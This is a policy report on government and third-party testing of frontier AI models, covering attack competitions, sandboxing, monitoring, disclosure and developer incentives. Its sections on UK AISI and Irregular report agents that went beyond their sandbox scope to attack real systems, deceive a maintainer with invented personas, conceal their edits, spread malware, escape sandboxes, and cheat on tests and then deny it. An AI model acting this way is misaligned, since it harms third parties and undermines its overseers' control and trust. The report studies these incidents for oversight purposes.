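Competitions can produce successful attacks cheaply. Gray Swan's competition offered $40,000 in prizes and produced 8,648 successful attacks, or less than $5 per attack. Many of these were presumably variations on the same few ideas, so each distinct weakness cost more. Participants attacked simulated scenarios and could put their text in only one fixed place, so they could not have found a flaw in a real product's login system. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier Gray Swan contest that let people hold longer conversations with the agents. In one example, an assistant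 disclosed another patient's medical records.

Gray Swan has since repeated the hijacking competition several times. In late 2026 it was also running a three-week bounty, sponsored by Reflection and other AI developers, for attacks on agents in the form that customers use, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). That bounty could uncover an attack like CAISI's if its rules allow participants to use ordinary software flaws as well as hidden text.

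Government testing probably costs the most per test. At $10 million a year, CAISI received about $17.5 million between its first agreements in August 2024 and May 2026, by which time it had completed more than 40 evaluations. That is at most about $440,000 per evaluation. CAISI's actual cost is lower because the money also pays for research and standards, but the figure excludes the time that developers' engineers spend on the tests.

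| Testers | What they are best placed to find | Main costs | Could they have found the ChatGPT Agent flaws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Flaws that take mixed expertise or classified knowledge | Public money, developer's staff time | Yes, CAISI found them |
| Private evaluators | Flaws in the area the developer assigns | Usually a fee, developer's staff time | Probably, with a broad enough assignment |
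| Bug bounties | Jailbreaks and unusual tricks | Rewards, time spent checking reports | Only if the rules covered them |
| Public competitions | Many reusable attacks on the model | Prizes, building the scenarios | Not in simulated scenarios |

A developer with limited money would probably do best to run a competition for attacks on the model itself and hire private specialists to test the rest of the product. Government testers could then focus on weapons risks and on attacks that combine several fields. CAISI has far too few people to look for every ordinary software flaw.

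### Which cases become public

Most of what outsiders know about these successes comes from the companies, since NIST and UK AISI both referred readers to the companies' accounts for details. A company has much more reason to describe a clever attack that its engineers fixed within a day than a flaw that took them six months to fix, or a test that took up a week of their time and found nothing.

The published cases are not enough to calculate how often government testers find serious flaws. If CAISI had tested 50 products and found a serious flaw in two, and the companies had written about only those two, the public record would look the same as if CAISI had tested two products and found a serious flaw in both. The published cases could also understate the rate, because the worst findings may be too dangerous or embarrassing to publish. The ChatGPT Agent case does prove that a government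 team can find a serious flaw in a product that its developer and several security firms have already tested.

The hijacking competition is less open to this kind of bias. Dziemian and colleagues reported a success rate for all 13 models, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose employees helped write the paper.

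## Keeping the models and the tests secure

Outside testing creates two dangers. A model, its helpful-only version or a list of its weaknesses may leak from the testers. An agent with its safeguards off may attack real computers instead of the simulated ones the testers built. In 2026 agents did this at UK AISI and at the private evaluator Irregular.

### Guarding the model and the findings

Testers can avoid holding a copy of the model by using an *API*, which lets their programs send prompts to the model on the developer's servers. A thief who breaks into the tester's systems then finds only the key to the API, which the developer can cancel. The developer can also log every query and look for signs of theft, such as a burst of queries at night from an unfamiliar address. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks testers to keep these keys outside the environment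 where the AI agent runs, so that the agent can't find and misuse them.

These measures don't protect the findings, which are stored on the tester's own machines. A universal jailbreak may fit on one page. Testers can limit how many people see it and check those people's backgrounds for debts, hidden foreign ties or past dishonesty. Vetting makes it harder for a spy to get hired, but it is less effective against an employee who becomes one later.

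A classified site adds physical protection, since staff typically leave their phones outside and work on an isolated network. But the engineers who have to fix the model may lack the clearance to read the results. The NNSA avoided this problem by writing its list of nuclear warning signs at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI appears to have published its rules for vetting testers or storing reported weaknesses, so outsiders can't judge how well the institutes guard them.

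### Containing an agent

The main protection against a runaway agent is a *sandbox*, a computing environment isolated from other systems. If the sandbox has no route to the internet, the agent can't reach other targets. But even a sealed sandbox can fail. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts a case that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which OpenAI's models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

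Testers therefore also need to log what an agent does and watch it as it works, so that they can stop an attack in progress instead of only helping the victims clean up afterward.

Someone also needs the authority to end a run without asking a manager first. Anthropic says the runs at Irregular in which Claude models broke into real systems each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. That is longer than most people's shifts, so a test plan should name the person in charge for each part of the run. Anthropic now asks testers for a monitor that alerts a human and ends the run, but it does not ask them to name that human in advance.

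### UK AISI's tests of July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, UK AISI compared a new cyber range with an existing one in 122 runs with seven models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It intended the agents to attack only the simulated networks. OpenAI reported that the prompt identified those networks and listed several systems as off limits, but did not specify what the agents could and could not do on the internet.

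In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. This difference is less reliable than it looks because the runs affected one another. One Mythos 5 agent left messages and account details in public for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents used them. GPT-5.6 Sol also used a login credential that another company's agent had left exposed.

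In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It used several invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them to run malicious code. It had mistaken two software developers unconnected to the test for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in what it found online, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

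The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. UK AISI found no evidence of real harm, but acknowledged that some actions had a limited effect outside the test. It also said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

The agents used a connection that UK AISI had given them, so they did not break out of the sandbox. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. Some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions, so the mistake does not fully explain what happened.

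Nobody had set up live monitoring of the runs. The institute's general security monitoring raised the alarm on the morning of 28 July, and staff ended all the runs within about an hour. By then, some of the misconduct may have gone on for up to three days.

UK AISI worked with GitHub, the platform where the agents had been most active, to remove what they had left behind and warn the users they had contacted. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and began searching old transcripts for similar behaviour. On 1 October, UK AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, with support from the NCSC. Staff now have to justify internet access for a test instead of granting it by default. The institute could now resume most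 evaluations.

Later that month, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported that in simulated replications of the test, Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Testers evidently cannot count on such a model to stop once it has reason to think its targets are real.

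### The tests at Irregular

Irregular, a Tel Aviv company with roughly 45 employees, tests a model for days or weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. It had meant to keep the models off the internet. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left a connection open.

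Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional target. It took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library, where 15 real systems installed it in about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials stolen from it to get further into the company's systems. A third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it identified the company as real.

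Anthropic found these three incidents by searching 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. It had used an AI agent for the search so that it could disclose the incidents quickly despite the number of transcripts, but the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January 2026, among those runs. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

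Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had written that everything around them was simulated. In September it concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased and its conduct as reckless. The two explanations are compatible, because the harm still could not have happened without the open connection.

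Other developers had used the same test environment. OpenAI reported that one of its models had also exploited a real website with the same name as a fictional target. Meta confirmed an incident in early August, and Google was the last to disclose one, in September. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular says all four companies' cases were one issue and that it told them in late July. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that on 7 August an Irregular spokesperson would not say whether any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected, although the company already knew about Google if its later account is right.

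Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that the internet access was unintentional and reports that the company has fixed the problem and added safeguards. A critic quoted by the news site The Record objected that the post named nobody as responsible for the fixes, gave no dates and gave outsiders no way to verify them.

### The halt and the new conditions

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. It restarted internal tests after a brief pause. Outside testers had to wait "several weeks", Reuters reported, but had resumed by 31 August. Irregular cut off internet access for every model it tests until it has a new way to contain them, according to an unnamed source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

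Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, the sandbox's only outside connection is to the model's API, and testers check this before every evaluation. They also have the model look for ways out of the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. They confirm that the task can be solved, because agents that cannot reach their target tend to look for another one.

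The prompt must state which targets and actions are allowed, and it must phrase the limits as instructions. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open by mistake. In that case, the statement "You do not have internet access" would be false, and it may lead the model to treat the real systems it finds as part of the exercise.

Testers must also monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. When Anthropic tried its own monitors on the Irregular incidents, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A separate monitor that reviews reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's mistaken claims about being in a simulation. A network traffic monitor is harder to mislead in this way, since a connection to a real website looks the same even if the model treats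 the website as simulated.

### Realism and containment

Testers switch off safeguards and give models realistic tools because they learn more that way. Anthropic says the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked what Claude did at Irregular, but a test with those safeguards on would not have measured the model's hacking ability.

Irregular says that a full test of hacking ability requires internet access (Johnson, 2026, *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*). A model without a connection may fail only because it lacks one common program, and the tester may then report it as less dangerous than it is.

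Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping a model offline was a matter of "basic control measures". That is a fair criticism of Irregular's tests, which nobody had meant to connect to the internet, but it applies less to UK AISI's, where the institute wanted the connection.

Testers can copy likely tools into the sandbox, but they have to guess which ones a model will need. They can allow access only to chosen websites, but an agent can misuse a site such as GitHub, which hosts useful tools but also lets users post code and messages. They can have other language models imitate the internet, as UK AISI did when it tested GPT-6 Astra for unrequested attacks, though Astra often suspected that its surroundings were fake. It seems sensible to start with a sealed sandbox and connect it to the internet only when the test result depends on it.

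Anthropic will consider allowing internet access in tests of its unreleased models if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop runs that go out of scope. This is a reasonable precaution, but it gives the developer a say in how realistic the test is, and a less realistic test may make its model look less capable.

### Who answers for the damage

UK AISI is part of a government department, so a person harmed by one of its tests would probably have to sue the government. The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 lets people sue the British government for its employees' negligence much as they could sue a private employer. The US Federal Tort Claims Act allows similar claims over federal employees, including CAISI's, but exempts many policy judgements. Government lawyers might argue that the decision to give an agent internet access was such a judgement. In either country, the victim would generally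 have to show that the testers were careless and that their carelessness caused the loss. It is uncertain how a court would treat an agent that did something its testers never intended.

The developer might share the blame, because it trained the model and agreed to switch off the safeguards. The British memoranda with OpenAI and Google DeepMind are not legally binding, so they cannot by themselves oblige either side to pay. A separate confidential contract could set how the institute and the developer split the cost, but it would not normally stop a victim from suing either of them. Martin wrote in August that significant questions about legal liability remained unanswered.

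The new standards are mostly about prevention. Anthropic's practices for testers do not cover compensation. OpenAI promised to review the rules for its outside tests, including when to stop a run and whom to notify of an incident. Irregular promised a paper on best practices but gave no date. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that contracts should also cover the evaluator's infrastructure, and that every test should leave a record that can later show whether a faulty set-up affected the test. With such a record, a victim could find out who left a connection open.

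Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which describes how it runs a review and does not admit legal liability. It has signed an agreement giving METR access to transcripts and staff to investigate the Irregular incidents, initially for eight weeks. UK AISI also planned a METR review of its own incident.

A victim may not know it has anything to claim for. Anthropic reached two of the companies before its July announcement and was still trying to contact the third. Neither of the two had noticed the break-ins. Developers and testers could agree on a deadline for warning victims without first settling who pays, so that victims could change their stolen passwords sooner.

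## Who sees the findings and whether they change a release

A government tester who finds a flaw in a model normally tells the developer first. The finding may then reach other agencies, the developer's system card and a public report. A different party decides at each step how much to pass on, and the public usually sees only the system card and the public report.

### From the testers to the developer

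The institutes have good reason to give developers full details of a weak safeguard, because a weakness is hard to fix if engineers can't reproduce it. The institutes may share less about a model's abilities, because a detailed report on a secret hacking test would reveal which attacks the government worries about, and perhaps which ones it uses itself.

Agencies other than CAISI also decide who sees test findings in the United States. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. In a letter to two White House officials, Senator Ted Budd (2026) noted that the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share these assessments with developers and researchers. A developer could therefore learn that its model had crossed the government's threshold without learning which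 tasks the model had solved.

A developer that receives only its model's score would find a mistaken result hard to challenge. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of the five models that cheated in UK AISI's hacking tests would not admit it when asked. The developer would need the transcript to show that a high score came from cheating.

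### Sharing within and between governments

CAISI coordinates its tests with defence and intelligence agencies, but NIST does not appear to have said whether a developer can object to CAISI passing on a result. Some of those agencies also buy AI systems, so a developer could in principle lose a contract because of a bad result.

Freedom-of-information laws in both countries let officials withhold trade secrets and material that could harm national security, so a journalist who asks for a test report may get very little. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for records on the White House's unpublished testing framework and received 132 pages (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

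The White House also reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relays a Politico report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September 2026. A senior US official told Politico that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had replied to Kelly's request for confirmation when the article appeared.

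UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, days before OpenAI released it, so the request evidently did not end British testing before release. But if American testers go first and the launch date doesn't change, UK AISI has less time to test. It may have had no time to test the September models before their release.

Developers can also report incidents to the government. In October 2026 the renamed CAISI, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies ask organisations to share information about such incidents and near-misses with CAISI and the NSA. The government could then learn of failures that its own tests missed, but only if developers choose to report them.

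### What developers put in their system cards

The developer writes the system card and decides how much of a government result to include. It can leave out a bad result, shorten it, or print only the figure from the most favorable test conditions.

Even so, developers sometimes publish outside findings that are awkward for them. OpenAI disclosed in its card for GPT-5.5 that UK AISI had broken the model's hacking safeguards in six hours. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* says that outside testing of GPT-6 Astra, including UK AISI's simulation of unrequested attacks, added "texture rather than reassurance" to OpenAI's own results.

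The card for GPT-6.2 Astra also includes outside results that disagree with OpenAI's. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's biological tests showed very little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. In hacking, UK AISI placed the model at the frontier, but Irregular's results showed no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. Readers who saw only one of these results would be misled.

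The table shows what is known about government testing of recent OpenAI and Anthropic models. "Unclear" does not mean that no test took place.

| Model (2026) | Government test before release | Length | Version tested | Government results in the system card or release-day figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos and Fable models | UK AISI | Unclear | Unclear | Several weaknesses found by UK AISI, none by CAISI |
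| GPT-5.6 (July) | UK AISI, and a US government assessment | Unclear | Unclear | Several weaknesses found by UK AISI, none by CAISI |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | UK AISI | Unclear | Cyber classifiers off | Rates of unrequested attacks under two sets of instructions |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Luna (September) | Unclear, with UK AISI reportedly told to wait | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | UK AISI | Four days | Pre-release version, cyber safeguards off | At least the overall finding on hacking |

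Google DeepMind and xAI have agreements with CAISI, but this does not mean that CAISI tested a particular model, such as Gemini 4 Argon or Grok 4.7. Meta has no announced agreement, though someone in government may still have tested Muse Spark 1.3.

The Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 cards don't include CAISI's findings, and outsiders can't tell why. CAISI may have found no weaknesses in those models, or it may have found some that it or the developer wanted to keep secret. It may instead have mainly measured the models' abilities, which would not produce a list of weaknesses.

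When an institute publishes its own findings, readers can compare them with the developer's account. For GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI later published a much higher rate of unrequested attacks than OpenAI had reported on release day. Without the institute's report, outsiders would not have known that the two rates differed.

### What the two institutes publish

UK AISI often names the American models it tests and gives the number of attempts, as it did for Claude Mythos Preview. It has published results embarrassing to developers, and an account of its own failure to contain agents in July 2026.

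The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does not publish everything it finds, and it does not appear to have explained how it chooses which results to publish. It began evaluating models in November 2023 but did not publish an analysis of trends across those evaluations until December 2025. When it released hacking results for two open-weight models in July 2026, it also cited similar tests it had run internally in 2025. Its reports on closed models tend to come out after the models are released, when customers may already be using them.

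In late 2024, CAISI, under its old name, and UK AISI together published results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Since then, CAISI's published model assessments have mostly covered Chinese systems, including DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking between those dates. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* called the model the most capable Chinese one at its release, but behind the leading American models.

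CAISI has fewer reasons to keep its results on foreign open-weight models secret. An American developer could respond to a critical report by giving CAISI less access, but CAISI can study open-weight models without a testing agreement. The reports also help with its task of tracking foreign competition.

The two institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3, Moonshot's next major model, shows how differently CAISI treats American models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated network, and finished it in 1 of 10 attempts. The "most cyber-capable U.S. models" averaged 28.5 steps. In a separate test of 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the American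 models did so for 20 flaws on average.

The text of the assessment doesn't name those American models. The institutes may have wanted to protect the developers, or US officials may have objected to naming the models. Secrecy about the network test can't be the reason, since UK AISI had already published results from the same test for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Readers can check the claim about Kimi K3, whose weights are public, much more easily than the claim about the unnamed models that outperformed it.

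### The June 2026 halt to CAISI's reports

On 9 June 2026, a week after the president signed the executive order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect. The article, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said the officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and that CAISI was still testing models internally and working with other agencies.

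White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. In the reply the newspaper printed, she neither confirmed nor denied the halt.

The unnamed sources also said the White House had told CAISI to remove its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department had taken down the section of its website on those agreements without explaining why.

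The dispute seems to have been partly about who should control testing. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and they resented Cairncross's growing influence. OpenAI urged the administration to preserve CAISI's power. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, warned that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment, whoever ran it.

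Members of Congress from both parties then raised the issue. Budd, a Republican, asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". In August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to explain why CAISI had been "blocked from publishing model assessment reports". He requested an answer by 1 September, but the department does not appear to have published one. Both letters cite the Wall Street Journal, so they do not independently confirm its account.

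The White House's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results as appropriate. Citing press reports, Khanna also wrote that CAISI had left such findings out of its latest evaluations. The Kimi K3 assessment covers only hacking, which is consistent with his complaint.

CAISI continued to publish some assessments after the reported halt. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* lists an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June. The Kimi K3 assessment followed on 23 July, and CAISI updated it in August. In October Scale AI published the chemistry benchmark it had developed with CAISI.

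On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft about measuring *uplift*, which is how much AI helps a person compared with working without it. The Associated Press was therefore too sweeping when it reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

These publications are consistent with a partial halt or one that officials later relaxed. CAISI still publishes methods and findings on Chinese models, but it does not appear to have published a full assessment of a named American frontier model since June. It rarely published one in the year before that, either. The halt may therefore have mainly ruled out future reports on American models.

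### Did findings change a release?

A finding could lead a developer to fix a safeguard before launch, withhold a feature or move the release date. There is much better public evidence of fixes than of withheld features or changed dates. The table separates changes that followed government findings from those that developers attribute to their own work.

| Release | Change | Origin of the change |
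|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent (July 2025) | OpenAI patched seven universal attacks | Findings by government testers |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | OpenAI updated its safeguards several times | A UK AISI jailbreak, alongside other outside testing |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | OpenAI limited the first release to trusted partners | A US government request for time to assess the model |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI restricted advanced hacking features and added monitoring | OpenAI's own account of the risks |
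| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses | Weaker jailbreak resistance, which OpenAI reports having observed |

In the first two cases, government testers prompted changes before launch. UK AISI could not check the final GPT-5.5 safeguards, so these cases don't establish that the changes were sufficient.

GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of a government affecting the timing of a release. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited a preview of the model to trusted partners at the US government's request, then launched it publicly on 9 July. The government asked for the limit so that it could assess the model's capabilities, so the findings of that assessment can't have prompted the request. It is not known whether the assessment led OpenAI to change anything before the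 public launch.

OpenAI withheld some of GPT-6 Astra's features on its own initiative. Before the release, it announced that only a group of testers would initially get the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities, with wider access for defensive work to follow. It also monitored the model for misaligned behaviour whenever customers used it with tools, which OpenAI says had a "significant compute cost". This monitoring addresses the kind of behaviour that UK AISI found in its simulation, so the institute's result may have contributed to the decision to monitor, though OpenAI does not appear to have credited it.

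OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra while UK AISI was still investigating the unrequested attacks. That may have been a reasonable choice, because the version released to customers had safeguards that the institute had switched off in its tests. But it shows that a serious unanswered question from a government test does not always delay a release.

Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals after observing "regressions in jailbreak resistance". He says this only partly solved the problem. OpenAI also planned to limit the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals to a smaller group that it had approved separately. In Mowshowitz's account, neither change came from a government finding.

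The public record could understate the institutes' influence. A developer might postpone a launch after a private warning and blame engineering delays, or withhold a feature after its own staff and an institute found the same danger. The record could also overstate that influence, because a company may credit an institute with a fix that its engineers were already planning. A developer could settle this by recording its planned launch date, planned features and known weaknesses before the institute starts work, then publishing what changed and why.

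### The arguments over secrecy

OpenAI withholds some details of attacks because criminals could use them. That reason applies only partly to results from capability tests. A report that a model can take over a small company's network warns defenders, but attackers can also learn from it which model's safeguards are worth trying to break.

Confidentiality may also encourage developers to be candid. A developer that shows testers its known weaknesses may stop doing so if they soon become public, and under a voluntary scheme it is free to stop. The AI Security Institute left Anthropic and OpenAI to describe the 2025 tests, which protected its relationship with the companies but also let them choose what the public learned about their products.

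Budd argues that test results should be published because they help other researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He also accepts that the NSA has a role in testing and thinks it can work with CAISI. His argument about Chinese models is the easiest for the administration to accept, since CAISI still publishes assessments of them, but it gives officials less reason to disclose what CAISI finds in an unreleased American model.

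Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that required secrecy, and that this approach drew attention away from risks to privacy, consumers and civil rights. He wants officials to explain their decisions publicly because they affect everyone. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether politics affects CAISI's findings, as other critics fear it will.

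Outsiders also can't easily check a company's claim that the government tested its model. For example, Anthropic reported that CAISI praised the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, but CAISI does not appear to have published anything that would let readers judge that praise. Its researchers may have spent weeks or only an afternoon attacking the safeguards, and they may have tested an early version rather than the final one.

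An institute could publish the test dates, the model version, its level of access, the number of attempts and whether it had checked the fixes without giving attackers a method. It could withhold descriptions of the attacks until the developer had repaired the weaknesses. Some developers might still object to a short statement that makes them look bad. The institute would be more likely to get their consent if it agreed on the format with them before testing starts, when neither side knows the results.

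## Why developers take part and why some hold back

A developer that dislikes an institute's terms can refuse the test, so voluntary testing lasts only as long as developers expect the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks.

### What a developer gains

The most direct benefit is skilled testing at public expense, though the developer has to contribute staff time. In 2025 OpenAI got vulnerability reports from both institutes this way. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, reports that UK AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, so a developer can expect useful findings.

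Government agencies can give developers some help that no private firm could sell them. For example, the NNSA, the US nuclear weapons agency, wrote a list of nuclear warning signs for Anthropic.

Testing can also make a developer's claims more believable. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it feared the model could exploit flaws in networks around the world. Sceptics could have dismissed this as advertising. UK AISI, the only government body outside the United States with access to the model, published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely, according to The New York Times. Little public evidence shows that customers choose a model because a government tested it, so developers may gain credibility mostly with experts, journalists and officials.

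Officials matter to developers because governments buy AI as well as regulate it. According to NIST, CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which does much of the US government's purchasing, evaluate AI that agencies might buy. A company that already works with CAISI's testers may find that process easier. But cooperation gives limited protection. Anthropic had an agreement with the American institute from 2024, and President Trump still ordered agencies to stop using its technology in February 2026.

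OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story in La Nación. OpenAI therefore probably doesn't find the tests a burden, although it might also prefer a friendly tester to a strict regulator.

Voluntary testing also gives developers an argument against stricter law. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) describes developers' interest in such testing as part of an attempt to keep strict American and British rules away. This is a journalist's interpretation of their motives, and events in Britain fit it. During the 2024 election campaign, Peter Kyle said he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. In February 2025, as technology secretary, he signed a voluntary memorandum with Anthropic, and that month the press reported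 that the government had delayed its plans to regulate AI. However, TIME attributes the delay to a wish to align with the Trump administration, which would have been reason enough without any voluntary testing.

### What a developer risks

The most obvious drawback of testing before release is delay. When Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to its free users in 2025, it said it wanted to get the model into more people's hands "asap". A developer in that much of a hurry will not welcome a two-week test. In 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while the US government assessed it.

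The risk of leaks is harder for developers to weigh, because the loss would be very large and the chance of it may be small, but nobody can estimate it well. Every outside team with access to a model gives spies another target. Budd, the Republican senator who asked the White House to let CAISI publish, also wrote that the government could not ignore the risk of adversaries stealing American technology, though he meant the threat in general. No theft of a model from either institute appears to have become public.

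A critical finding can do more damage when it comes from a government. When CAISI published its tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, it quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". An American developer could probably expect kinder treatment from this administration, but competitors could still quote a critical report to customers. A developer warned in writing about a flaw also can't plead ignorance if that flaw later harms someone.

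Officials may also act on what they learn from testing. The suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026 may deter developers from showing the government a powerful model early. But keeping a model from testers only partly protects a developer, because officials can also step in after release.

### A two-developer example

A developer that submits to testing bears the whole burden, but its rivals get some of the benefit because public trust in AI helps them too. In an illustrative example with invented numbers, two developers each decide whether to let an institute test their next model. Testing sets a developer back 2 points in delay, staff time and risk, and finds flaws worth 1 point to it. Each test also gives both developers 0.75 points in public trust, even if only one of them takes part.

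If only one developer tests, it gets 1 + 0.75 − 2 = −0.25, while its rival gets 0.75 from the added trust without paying for a test. If both test, each gets the trust from two tests, for a total of 1 + 1.5 − 2 = 0.5.

| What one developer gets | Rival tests | Rival abstains |
|---|---|---|
| It tests | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| It abstains | 0.75 | 0 |

A developer is better off by 0.25 if it abstains, whatever its rival does, so both abstain and get nothing. Each would get 0.5 if both took part, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

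Now suppose that the government's help, such as knowledge of real weapons, is worth 0.5 to any developer that tests. A developer then gets 1 if both test and 0.25 if it tests alone, so testing is the better choice whatever its rival does. Any help worth more than 0.25 would be enough to make it so.

As the number of developers grows, each still gains the same amount by abstaining, but more is at stake. If five developers all test without government help, each gets a payoff of 2.75, but any one of them could get 3 by abstaining.

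The conclusion depends on the numbers. If a tested company kept an extra 0.3 in trust for itself, perhaps because its own customers noticed, it would test without any help. If a late launch let a rival take its customers, raising the cost from 2 to 3, help worth 0.5 would no longer be enough.

The model also leaves out several factors. Developers face this choice with every new AI model, so one may test now to encourage its rival to test next time. A frightening result could reduce trust in the whole industry. Officials can put pressure on a company that abstains, as the administration did with Meta. Developers can also take part only partially, by handing an AI model over late or giving testers only an ordinary account. This is less of a burden and may earn nearly as much trust if the public can't tell the difference.

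### The missing access of 2024

In 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given UK AISI their models before release, despite the agreement at the Bletchley Park summit. Only London-based Google DeepMind had done so, according to the report. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, relayed the report in its newsletter and concluded that the commitments seemed to have fallen through.

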